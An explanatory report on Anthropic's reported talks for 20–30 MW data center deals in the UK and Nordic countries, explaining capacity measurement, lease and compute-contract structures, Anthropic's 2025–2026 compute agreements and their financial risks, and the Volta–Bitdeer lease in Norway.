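# Anthropic's talks for 20–30 MW of data center capacity in the UK and Nordic countries (September 2026)

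## How data center capacity is measured and rented

On 18 September 2026, CNBC reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, had held talks about data center deals of roughly 20 to 30 megawatts (MW) in the UK and the Nordic countries. CNBC cited four unnamed people, according to 李's article *OpenAI、Anthropic开始“抢小单”！AI算力争夺转向20–30MW小型数据中心* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Press coverage of the talks identifies no operator or site and reports no price or signed contract, and the megawatt figure can mean two different things.

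### IT capacity and facility power

Data center companies sell capacity by electrical power because power limits how many computers a building can run. Floor area is a poor guide because two rooms of the same size can differ twentyfold in the power their computers use. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that operators most often still put the power draw of a typical rack (a cabinet of servers) on their site at 4 to 5 kilowatts, but a few sites now have racks above 100. The number of chips is also a poor measure because the building outlasts them. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, from the industry newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), points out that a building Anthropic leases today can take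 whichever of these chips arrive when construction finishes.

IT capacity, which developers often call "critical IT load", is the power available to a data center's computers. Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026) equates it with the capacity of the uninterruptible power supply, the equipment that keeps the computers on when the grid fails. Facility power is all the power the site draws, including IT capacity, cooling, conversion losses and other overheads.

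Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is facility power divided by the power the IT equipment uses. A site with a PUE of 1.0 would have no overhead. Donnellan and colleagues put the average for 2026 at 1.52, but new sites routinely reach 1.3 or lower where the design and climate allow cooling with outside air or evaporation. Old buildings pull the average up. When sites are weighted by size, the average drops to 1.36, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026).

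Take a new site with 25 MW of IT capacity, the middle of the range that CNBC reported, and a PUE of 1.3:

25 MW × 1.3 = 32.5 MW of facility power

Most of the extra 7.5 MW goes into cooling and electrical losses. At the survey average PUE of 1.52, the same computers would need 38 MW. PUE is averaged over a year, so the grid connection has to be somewhat larger than these figures to cover the hottest days.

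李 repeats CNBC's figure of 20 to 30 MW without saying whether it covers the whole facility or only the computers. If it covers the whole facility, a 25 MW site with a PUE of 1.3 has about 19 MW for its computers, nearly a quarter less than the 25 MW they would have under the other reading.

A data center with 25 MW of IT capacity could run roughly 11,000 to 14,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, based on plans for one site in Texas. In October 2025 the British company Nscale said it would install about 104,000 of the chips there, at a site of up to 240 MW, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Cuts Fourth Nscale Deal With Texas AI Data Center* (2025). If the 240 MW is IT capacity, that is 2.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the processors, memory and networking around it, which gives the lower estimate. The higher estimate assumes the 240 MW is facility power. Both are rough and apply only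 to this generation of Nvidia's chips.

Megawatts measure how fast a site uses electricity, and its electricity bill also depends on how long it runs. A site drawing 32.5 MW day and night for a year would use about 285 gigawatt hours. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that data centers worldwide will use 565 terawatt hours in 2026, roughly two thousand times as much.

### Who stands between the power line and the AI company

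A utility runs the local grid and grants the connection to it. The site owner holds the land, the permits and the right to that connection. A site with a working connection is called a powered site, and these have become hard to find in some markets. In London, power "is now constrained in the key cloud locations", said Rupert Duckworth of the property firm Savills, quoted in *Europe AI data centres seek cheaper, quicker energy and land* (Jessop, 2026).

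The law firm Foley (2026) distinguishes data center developers, who secure land and permits and manage construction, from operators, who run the finished facility and monitor its energy use. It lists CyrusOne and QTS as developers and Equinix and NTT as operators. Financiers such as KKR and Blue Owl fund the work, and manufacturers such as Nvidia supply the equipment.

The operator may rent the building directly to the company that will use the computers, but often a cloud company rents the space and sells computing to that company. The large cloud companies are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Neoclouds, such as Nscale, Volta and Crusoe, are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. In August 2026, the neocloud Nebius agreed to lease space for Nvidia hardware at the operator Vantage's campus in Newport, South Wales, the trade publication Capacity reported. Nebius is Vantage's tenant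 there and sells computing to its own customers. "Tenant" can therefore refer to either the cloud company or its customer, and an AI company is usually the last of several tenants.

Companies can fill more than one role in the supply chain. Nscale develops sites and also rents out chips, and its Monarch campus in West Virginia is to have its own power plant, which does part of a utility's job. The large cloud companies both compete with neoclouds and rent from them. Capelouto (2026) reports in *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* that both companies were in talks for the Monarch capacity that Anthropic eventually took. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all supply Anthropic with computing, invest in it and buy its products. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers need computing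 for their own AI and could serve themselves first.

### The data center lease

Under a data center lease, the landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and the tenant brings the computers. Anthropic's twenty-year lease with the developer TeraWulf, for example, covers about 401 MW at a campus in Kentucky, with delivery across 2027 and 2028, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* in the newsletter capefearadvisors.

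The landlord borrows to build. By July 2026 TeraWulf was seeking $3.5 billion for the site, according to *Weekly Data Centre News* (datacentrenews, 2026). The lender ultimately relies on the tenant's promise to pay rent, so a young tenant may need a stronger company to back it. By June 2026 Anthropic had discussed financial support from Google to help secure its leases, according to London Mercury's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*, which relayed reporting by The Information.

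The tenant must then obtain the chips, which are usually the larger expense. At Monarch, where the developer is paying for everything, chips account for $47 billion of the projected $71 billion cost, according to figures in The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal*. Anthropic also leases chips to avoid paying such sums up front. In one arrangement, a separate financing company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to capefearadvisors.

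Anthropic's leases for Broadcom equipment last five years, while some of its power and facility contracts last twenty. Global Data Center Hub takes these terms from Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US regulator before selling shares to the public. In the S-1, Anthropic describes its strategy as securing buildings early and delaying the larger spending on chips. This strategy gives it flexibility about hardware but very little about the building.

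A tenant still owes rent if demand for its models falls. Some of Anthropic's twenty-year contracts have payments that rise every year, and some make it pay for a gas plant's fuel with no upper limit. The tenant could fill the building with newer chips or perhaps sublet it, but could not return the building to avoid the rent. The landlord loses money only if the tenant stops paying altogether, and it would then have an empty building with a power supply, which someone else may want. The owner of the chips would have used hardware that loses value each year, which helps explain why lenders wanted Broadcom's guarantee.

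### The compute contract

A compute contract covers all of this in one price. The supplier finds the building and the power, buys and installs the chips, and charges for working machines. Anthropic's agreement with Nscale is a compute contract, priced at $45 billion for 460 MW at Monarch. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, gives its term as six years. Nscale's price includes the chips, though Capelouto calls the agreement a lease, as journalists often do.

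The price comes to about $16 million per megawatt per year. At the same rate, 25 MW would cost around $400 million a year, or $2.4 billion over six years. Nobody has reported a price for the European talks, and a small site in another country might cost more or less. A 25 MW deal could be a contract worth billions or a far smaller one for an empty building, so capacity alone doesn't determine its value.

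Here the supplier borrows for the chips as well as the building, and the customer's promise to pay supports the whole debt. Some suppliers are very new; Volta was seven months old at the time of its deal with Anthropic. That deal involves a $1.3 billion standby letter of credit from J.P. Morgan, which is the bank's promise to pay if the party it covers does not. The news site Forkast says this moves credit risk from Volta to established institutions.

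Compute contracts tend to be shorter than building leases, but the loss from falling demand depends on the exit terms, which vary widely. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as the capacity arrives. Anthropic therefore bears the risk of losing customers, while the cloud companies bear the risk of construction delays. Nscale's position looks similar. *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the potential payments under four of Nscale's contracts at up to about $44.6 billion, all of which depend on delivery and on the service staying available.

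Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns AI data centers, works differently. It runs to May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month, but either side can cancel with ninety days' notice, capefearadvisors reports. Anthropic could cancel if demand collapsed, leaving SpaceX to find another customer, but it could also lose the chips during a boom, when it needed them most.

Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut usage or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Yet EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, counted $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations in the company's S-1 amendment of 10 November 2026. A 25 MW site would add very little to that total.

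### Training and inference

Training is the computation that produces a model. It usually runs on many chips working in step, each handling part of the calculation and constantly exchanging results with the others, so developers generally want them in one cluster. A training run ends when the model is finished.

Inference means running a trained model to answer users' requests. It continues for as long as people use the model, and the amount of computing it needs rises and falls with demand. Requests are mostly independent of each other, so a company can divide the work between sites.

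AI training and inference both need densely packed hardware that uses a lot of power. When Donnellan and colleagues asked operators which applications drive their densest racks, 21 percent named AI training and 21 percent named AI inference, the first time the two were level in their survey. Across all data center work worldwide, the property firm JLL estimates that training made up 14 percent in 2025 and inference 9 percent, in figures cited by 李. JLL expects inference to overtake training by 2027.

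Anthropic's own split is less clear. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, which includes training and much else. But Global Data Center Hub puts Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense for the same six months at $8.9 billion. The two accounts must define their categories differently, so an exact ratio taken from either would be unreliable.

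### From a server room to a gigawatt campus

A 25 MW data center is big by the standards of ordinary business computing. In the 2026 survey behind Uptime Institute's capacity figures, two in five respondents worked at or knew best a site with less than 3 MW of IT capacity, and only 24 percent named one with 30 MW or more, up from 12 percent in 2023. More than half of the respondents run data centers for their own company's use, so the survey represents the traditional industry better than AI.

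The smallest AI projects are roughly at the top of that scale. The developer Galaxy recently finished the first phase of its Helios campus, with 133 MW of IT capacity for the neocloud CoreWeave. At the high end is a 5 gigawatt (GW) campus in Abu Dhabi. Knight Frank's *Data Centres Global Forecast Report 2026* treats it as a sign of the move toward very large sites, alongside smaller ones near cities for inference. One gigawatt is 1,000 MW, or forty sites of 25 MW.

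| Capacity | Site | Compared with 25 MW | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 MW | Galaxy's Helios campus, first phase | 5 times | datacentrenews |
| 240 MW | Nscale's Texas site for Microsoft | 10 times | Bloomberg |
| 401 MW | TeraWulf's Kentucky campus, Anthropic's lease | 16 times | capefearadvisors |
| 460 MW | First of three buildings at Nscale's Monarch campus | 18 times | Capelouto |
| 3 GW | OpenAI's development plan in Georgia | 120 times | 李 |
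| 5 GW | Abu Dhabi AI campus | 200 times | Knight Frank |
| 8 GW | OpenAI's development plan in Ohio | 320 times | 李 |

The comparisons are approximate because companies do not always specify whether they mean IT capacity or facility power, and several of these sites are still in planning. Anthropic's largest agreements cover more capacity than most of the sites in the table. Forkast lists up to 5 GW with Amazon and another 5 GW with Google and Broadcom, though each figure is the total for an agreement, not a single campus.

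## Anthropic's computing deals outside Europe, November 2025 to August 2026

Until late 2025, Anthropic rented its computing from cloud companies, mainly Amazon. Over the next ten months it rented far more from them and also began to arrange buildings, power and chips for itself.

### The first sites built for Anthropic

On 12 November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion plan to build data centers in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a British company that runs clusters of AI chips. Sites were to open throughout 2026. Anthropic did not say how many megawatts the sites would provide or over what period it would spend the money. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025), this was the first major build-out Anthropic had taken on directly instead of through a cloud company.

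Anthropic called the $50 billion an investment, while Fluidstack (2025) called it a deal with Anthropic. "Deal" seems more accurate, because other companies were paying for most of the construction and Anthropic was promising them rent. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment, Global Data Center Hub reports, but by 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

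Anthropic signed a cloud contract with Microsoft in the same month. Claw Times, a small news site that relayed Anthropic's own list of its deals, describes it as a $30 billion partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia for capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Sean reports that the $44.9 billion minimum in Anthropic's later securities filing covers November 2026 to June 2033.

In December 2025, the developer Hut 8 joined Anthropic and Fluidstack in a plan for between 245 and 2,295 MW of US data centers, according to *US AI infrastructure set for major expansion* (Milburn, 2025). Hut 8 would build the data centers, and Fluidstack would operate the computers.

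By February 2026, Anthropic was discussing at least 10 GW of capacity over the next several years, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, and had hired former Google managers to lead the work. The Decoder reported these details in *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans*, citing The Information. Anthropic lacked a strong credit rating to borrow against, and Google had already agreed to act as guarantor for a data center in Louisiana.

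### The shortage in spring 2026

Anthropic had prepared for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei said in May, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Amodei blamed that growth for the company's "difficulties with compute". Customers kept running into usage limits. Anthropic signed or announced three large computing agreements in about a month.

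The first deal, with Google and Broadcom, covers "multiple gigawatts" of Google's TPUs from 2027. Anthropic (2026) announced it on 6 April and said the vast majority of the computers would be in the United States. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU 'Groundbreaking' Deals To Drive AI Capacity* reports that Broadcom told the US securities regulator about 3.5 GW of this would come through it. Anthropic's May list gives 5 GW for the whole agreement. The two figures are compatible if Google supplies the rest.

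Anthropic announced no price, but its later filing includes two relevant amounts. A hosting contract signed with Google in March commits Anthropic to spending at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033. Sean reports that further TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 would add an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. It is unclear how far either amount overlaps with the April announcement.

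On 20 April, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to 5 GW of capacity, mainly on Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic expected "meaningful compute" within three months and nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026. Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic the same day, with up to $20 billion more to follow, on top of the $8 billion it had already invested. Anthropic said in the announcement that consumer growth had made its service less reliable, especially at peak hours.

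The third supplier was SpaceX. On 6 May, Anthropic said that "within the month" it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic loosened usage limits for most paying subscribers at the same time.

SpaceX disclosed the fee of $1.25 billion a month and the exit clause two weeks later, when it filed to sell shares. Willison (2026) quotes the passage, which also includes a reduced fee for May and June 2026, while the capacity ramped up. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total of the monthly payments. Dividing the fee by 300 MW would give a misleading price per megawatt because the agreements also cover an undisclosed part of a second data center, Colossus II.

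Elon Musk then disputed that SpaceX had made a three-year commitment. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he described the Colossus 1 agreement as a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the computers back "if compute gets super tight". His account is mostly consistent with the filing. Anthropic pays until 2029 if neither side cancels, so $45 billion is closer to a maximum than a guaranteed sum.

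Anthropic also has a multi-year contract with the neocloud CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion. capefearadvisors found it in a CoreWeave press release but not in any of its securities filings.

### Leases and Google's guarantee

By June 2026 Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease US data centers with a combined capacity of more than 1 GW, and it planned to manage the sites itself. The Information reported this, and Reuters relayed the report in The Star's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (2026). Anthropic had announced none of it, and preliminary agreements can fall through. If both figures are near their lower bounds, the average site would have about 80 MW, roughly three times the size of the sites Anthropic later discussed in Europe. That would mean Anthropic was already willing to assemble a gigawatt from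 fairly small sites.

Anthropic wanted Google's backing so that its landlords could borrow enough to build. Under a guarantee, Google pays the rent if Anthropic does not, so the lender can rely on Google's credit.

By then, Google had guaranteed up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centers it does not own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September, according to *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026). This total may include guarantees for tenants other than Anthropic. Dina describes the guarantees as a way for Google to sell TPUs, which need data centers to house them.

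Anthropic's discussions about a guarantee led to an agreement in Texas at the end of July. Google agreed to back four Anthropic leases there and contracts for power from a 1.6 GW gas plant on the site, according to Quartz (2026), citing reports by CNBC and Reuters. The financing includes a $14 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with a longer one. Google limited its backing to the minimum the lenders would accept and expected about 20 percent of the project's equity in return.

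### AMD, Theseus and Nscale

In July, the press also reported that Anthropic was in talks with Meta, the owner of Facebook. Anthropic announced an agreement with the chip company AMD that month, but accounts of it conflict. Some describe a $5 billion deal, while others describe an investment of up to $5 billion and a purchase of up to 2 GW of chips.

The companies' joint press release, published by AMD on 22 July, supports the second version. Anthropic will deploy up to 2 GW of AMD's MI450 series chips, starting with the first gigawatt in the first half of 2027. Separately, AMD has committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic later, so that money goes from the supplier to the customer. The release does not give a price for the chips. Five billion dollars would also be far too little to pay for the whole order. At the rate of the Nscale contract, which includes buildings and power, 2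 GW would cost more than $30 billion a year.

In an earlier deal, by contrast, AMD gave OpenAI warrants (rights to buy shares) for up to roughly 10 percent of its stock, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*.

On 10 August Anthropic announced a partnership with Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. They are setting up Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements. According to Macquarie (2026), GIC and funds managed by Macquarie will own Theseus and provide most of the equity for each project. Anthropic will be the anchor tenant, the main customer whose rent supports the financing. It also promised to cover any rise in consumers' electricity prices that the sites cause.

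The partners will look first in the United States. They did not publish a capacity or an opening date, and Chief Investment Officer's *Anthropic, GIC, Macquarie Team Up on Data Center Development* notes that they gave no total for the investment. They also did not say whether lenders would want Google's guarantee again. In August, Theseus was still an agreement to look for sites, but it moved Anthropic further from its old position as a cloud customer than any earlier deal, because the company exists to build for one tenant.

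The Nscale contract, by contrast, has a site, a price and a date. Kobie reports that Anthropic is to start using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at the Monarch campus at the end of 2027. Neither company had confirmed the contract when the news came out, and an Nscale spokesperson would not confirm the details.

Anthropic's 460 MW is about a third of the campus's planned 1.3 GW. Schulz's *Mason County Data Center Reportedly Nets Muli-Billion Dollar Client* says Nscale had earlier announced a letter of intent for Microsoft to take all of its capacity there, but that deal reportedly collapsed over the summer. Nscale had another strong reason to want a large new customer, because it was weeks away from trying to list its shares in the United States, and The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale* says the outlet had already questioned its contract backlog.

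### The agreements compared

The table lists the main agreements by the date the companies signed them or the news came out. A dash marks a term that the sources in the last column do not give.

| Date and partner | Contract type | Capacity | Price and length | First use | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025, Fluidstack | Custom-built data centers | – | $50 billion | During 2026 | Announced | Anthropic |
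| Nov 2025, Microsoft | Compute contract | – | At least $44.9 billion, to June 2033 | Nov 2026 | Announced; minimum from filing | Sean, Claw Times |
| Dec 2025, Hut 8 and Fluidstack | Data center development | 245 to 2,295 MW | – | – | Announced | Milburn |
| Apr 2026, Google and Broadcom | Compute contract | Multiple GW, about 3.5 GW through Broadcom | – | From 2027 | Announced | Anthropic, CRN |
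| Apr 2026, Amazon | Compute contract | Up to 5 GW | Over $100 billion, ten years | Within three months | Announced | Anthropic |
| May 2026, SpaceX | Compute contract | Over 300 MW, plus part of Colossus II | $1.25 billion a month to May 2029, with 90 days' notice | Within a month | Announced; price from filing | Axios, Willison |
| June 2026, unnamed US landlords | Preliminary data center leases | Over 1 GW | – | – | Reported | The Star |
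| July 2026, TeraWulf | Data center lease | About 401 MW | Twenty years | 2027 to 2028 | In TeraWulf's filing | capefearadvisors |
| July 2026, AMD | Chip supply | Up to 2 GW | – | First half of 2027 | Announced | AMD |
| July 2026, Texas project | Four data center leases | 1.6 GW gas plant | $14 billion bridge loan | – | Reported | Quartz |
| Aug 2026, Theseus | Data center leases | – | "Long-term" | – | Announced | Macquarie |
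| Summer 2026, Nscale | Compute contract | 460 MW | About $45 billion, six years | End of 2027 | Reported | Kobie |

Adding up the capacity column would count some megawatts twice. For example, AMD's 2 GW is an amount of chips, which Anthropic could install in a building it leases under another row. The Amazon and AMD deals are also for "up to" 5 GW and 2 GW, so Anthropic may never use the full amounts.

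### How long Anthropic has to wait

Anthropic got computing capacity quickly only from suppliers that already had it. SpaceX handed over a working data center within weeks, and Amazon was adding to the more than one million Trainium chips Anthropic was already using. By contrast, Microsoft's commitment begins a year after signing. The Google and Broadcom chips start arriving at least nine months after the announcement, and Nscale's more than a year after the news of the contract.

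Most of these start dates are only planned, and data center projects often run late. In late October Microsoft told investors that some of the AI chips it rents from other companies were arriving later than expected, Sean reports. Lambda, another neocloud, missed a lease deadline, and Anthropic may now terminate its $34.9 billion contract, according to a November note by the analyst Patience. The waits in the table are probably closer to minimums than averages.

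Short-term computing, which Anthropic buys when demand exceeds its long-term supply, costs more than capacity under a long contract, and suppliers can take it back sooner. SpaceX, for example, can give notice from January 2027 on one of its two agreements and from March on the other. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, put Anthropic's spending on short-term computing at $5.0 billion in one quarter. Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.9 billion.

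The replacements may not be ready by then. Cape Fear Advisors counted $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments as conditional on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or open to termination. Anthropic expects to incur only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. So during its September 2026 talks with data center companies in Europe, Anthropic had contracts for many gigawatts, but it could not yet use most of that capacity and might lose part of what it was using.

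### Who carries the financial risk

If demand for Claude falls, Anthropic takes the first loss because it still owes the cloud companies minimum payments. It can end the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. The Microsoft contract is slightly more flexible because Anthropic can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

Other companies would lose money if Anthropic could not pay at all. Google would owe rent on the leases it has guaranteed. The owners of Theseus would lose the main tenant of their purpose-built data centers. Broadcom backs much of the debt on Anthropic's leased chips. Forkast put that debt at $71 billion in August, a total that appears to include the $35 billion arrangement that capefearadvisors found in company filings and a second round of $36 billion that was still preliminary.

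These backers make Anthropic's projects easier to finance, but they could all lose money if Anthropic's business falters. Google would be affected in several ways because it is a shareholder in Anthropic, a supplier to it, a guarantor of its rent and probably a part-owner of the Texas project. When Broadcom disclosed the April agreement, it told investors that Anthropic's use of the new capacity depends on Anthropic's "continued commercial success".

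Much of the risk with the newer suppliers comes from construction and borrowing. Patience writes that up to $44.6 billion of Anthropic's contracts with Nscale depends on financing that Nscale had not found by November. If the capacity never arrived, Anthropic would owe nothing for it, but it would have lost a year or more that it could have spent looking for other suppliers, and its customers would be short of computing power.

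### Has Anthropic committed too much or too little?

Some of the doubts are about where the money comes from. O'Brien (2025), in *Anthropic says new $50B investment in data centers*, discussed the Fluidstack plan alongside worries about an AI bubble and circular deals, in which a supplier invests in a customer who then spends the money on the supplier's products. The Amazon and AMD agreements fit that description. But Amazon's new investment is at most $25 billion, about a quarter of what Anthropic promised to spend with it over ten years. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors, so circular funding cannot account for most of the spending.

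The mismatch between Anthropic's costs and its income is a more serious problem. Kahn reports that about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can leave at short notice. In June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, but it has roughly $70 billion in computing and infrastructure payments due in the twelve months after September. Anthropic acknowledges in its securities filing that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments and that it expects growth to slow.

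Anthropic's main reply is that computing pays for itself. It reported more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar spent on compute, and Forlini's figures for the second quarter of 2026 support this, with $11.6 billion of revenue against $5.6 billion of compute costs. The ratio fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter because revenue rose 47 percent from the previous quarter while compute costs rose 77 percent. Some of the increase in costs may reflect higher prices for capacity bought at short notice, in which case the ratio could recover as the long contracts begin.

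Anthropic is also trying to bring its income closer to its costs by offering businesses lower rates if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. At the end of September it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice the payments due over the following year.

The later years are harder to judge. Anthropic projects that it will incur $451.6 billion of these obligations before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes, or roughly $106 billion a year on average. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow by more than half to cover that average, before salaries or any other cost. Another quarter of growth like the third's would nearly be enough, but a long slowdown would leave Anthropic with bills it could not easily reduce.

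OpenAI has made the opposite criticism, saying in April 2026 that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep to not acquire enough compute". GeekWire reported the remark a week later, when the Amazon agreement came out. As a competitor, OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's customers had also noticed the shortage, which lasted well beyond the spring. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, cited by Patience, 62 percent of companies using Claude said that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Google's Gemini.

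## Anthropic's move into Europe, April to August 2026

In April 2026, the month of its big agreements with Google and Amazon, Anthropic advertised for someone in London to negotiate data center deals across Europe. In August, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had agreed to buy computing from Volta, a new company that planned to supply part of it from a converted bitcoin mine in Norway.

### The London advertisement

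Anthropic's *Transaction Principal* advertisement offered £225,000 to £270,000 a year and asked for at least ten years' experience in data center leasing or similar work. A job board's copy, Anthropic's *Data Center Transaction Principal, Europe* (2026), gives the posting date as 31 March. The person hired would invite proposals from developers, choose between them and negotiate the main terms. They would then get Anthropic's lawyers, engineers, network planners and finance staff to agree on the lease, and take it from letter of intent to signing. A separate "Compute Markets" team handled European strategy and government relations.

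Anthropic preferred applicants who had worked for developers over those who had worked as brokers. The job included getting projects ready for construction "through a developer or directly", so Anthropic was at least considering doing some of a developer's work itself. The company told applicants that this was "not an established leasing org" and that they would have to devise the process while making the deals.

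The job was based in London, the only city Anthropic named. Anthropic wanted someone who knew the "FLAP-D hubs", industry shorthand for Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, and "emerging markets like the Nordics and Southern Europe". These markets include the UK and the Nordic countries, where CNBC later reported that Anthropic was seeking capacity, but they also include much of the rest of Europe. Anthropic listed them as markets applicants should know, without saying it would lease there.

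The advertisement is good evidence that Anthropic wanted to sign its own leases in Europe, because a company that planned to keep buying from cloud companies would have little use for a leasing specialist. It is weak evidence about anything more specific, because Anthropic gave no capacity, budget or opening date, and companies sometimes drop plans after advertising jobs for them. Europe was also one of several regions where Anthropic was hiring: it advertised the same role in Sydney in almost the same words, and in Tokyo it wanted someone to negotiate deals in Japan.

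In late August, another job board listed a nearly identical London post at Anthropic, *Transaction Principal, EU*. Anthropic may not have filled the first post, or it may have wanted a second negotiator.

In another job advertisement, Anthropic sought an energy specialist, based anywhere in the EU, to lead "multi-hundred megawatt procurement efforts" and deal with grid companies and regulators in several countries. The phrase suggests the overall scale but not the size of each site, since several hundred megawatts could be one large campus or ten or more sites of 25 MW. The job covered EU countries, which include Sweden, Finland and Denmark but not Norway or the UK.

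### A lease and a compute contract in Norway

Bloomberg reported on 4 August that in the Norwegian deal Anthropic agreed to buy $10 billion of computing from Volta over six years, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Deal Underpins Bitdeer’s $4.7 Billion Norway AI Lease*. Only part of that computing is to come from Norway, and the deal did not require Anthropic to lease anything.

The Norwegian site is in Tydal, a municipality of 770 people about 25 kilometers from the Swedish border. It belongs to Bitdeer, a Singapore-based company that mines bitcoin by running computers day and night to earn new coins. Bitdeer's founder, Jihan Wu, earlier helped start Bitmain, a large maker of mining machines. Bitdeer bought the data center in 2024 from its Norwegian owners, one of whom, Professor Haakon Bryhni, is still its chairman.

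Bitcoin mines attract AI companies because they already have a lot of power. The Tydal mine began operating in 2021, long before Volta arrived, and Bitdeer started converting it before announcing a tenant. On 30 March, Bitdeer (2026) said it had hired a Norwegian contractor, Data Center Installations, to turn the 180 MW site into an AI data center, mainly for other companies' Nvidia computers. Bryhni told the newspaper Adresseavisen that Bitdeer had thrown out the mining machines by the summer.

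Bitdeer provides the building in Norway, along with its power and cooling. Volta leases the space from Bitdeer, buys Dell computers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and runs them there. If Bloomberg is right, Anthropic pays Volta to use the computers to serve Claude.

| | Data center lease | Compute contract |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Bitdeer's subsidiary Tydal Data Center | Volta |
| Customer | Volta's subsidiary Volta Tydal | Anthropic, according to Bloomberg |
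| What the customer gets | Building, power and cooling at Tydal | Use of Nvidia chips, partly at Tydal |
| Length | 16 years, with an exit after 10 | 6 years |
| Value | About $4.7 billion | About $10 billion |
| Who made it public | Bitdeer | Bloomberg |

Bitdeer and Volta signed the lease in June, but Bitdeer said on 29 June that the lease still depended on Volta's arrangements with its customer and suppliers. So Volta probably had to secure an AI company's business before it was bound to rent the building. The Energy Mag's *Bitdeer Signs Conditional Lease for Norway AI Data Center Site* reported that Bitdeer expected the lease to take effect within a month. Bitdeer had not yet named Volta or given a price, and its shares fell about 7 percent on 29 June, according to The Block's *Bitdeer stock pops and drops on $4.7 billion AI data center lease*. They were up 8 percent on the morning of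 4 August, when Bitdeer disclosed Volta's name and the price.

### What Volta has promised to pay

Under the terms in Bitdeer's August release (Bitdeer, 2026), Volta will pay the full $4.7 billion if it stays for all 16 years. It can leave after ten years without a fee, or extend the lease once by eight years, which would bring the total to about $8.0 billion. The payments average $202 per kilowatt per month and rise by 3 percent a year. Volta also reimburses Bitdeer for electricity, so Bitdeer is not exposed to power prices.

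Volta's firm commitment is therefore well below the headline figure. With payments rising 3 percent a year, a total of $4.7 billion over 16 years means a first-year payment of about $233 million and a ten-year total of about $2.7 billion. The same calculation gives $8.0 billion over 24 years, which matches Bitdeer's figure.

Bitdeer also wanted protection in case Volta, its young tenant, failed to pay. It expects bank letters of credit worth about $1.3 billion, which would cover a little under half of Volta's first ten years of payments. Bitdeer says affiliates of J.P. Morgan and a second large bank will arrange the letters, although Forkast described a single letter from J.P. Morgan. The second bank may be Goldman Sachs, since Wu thanked it along with J.P. Morgan in the Norwegian version of the announcement.

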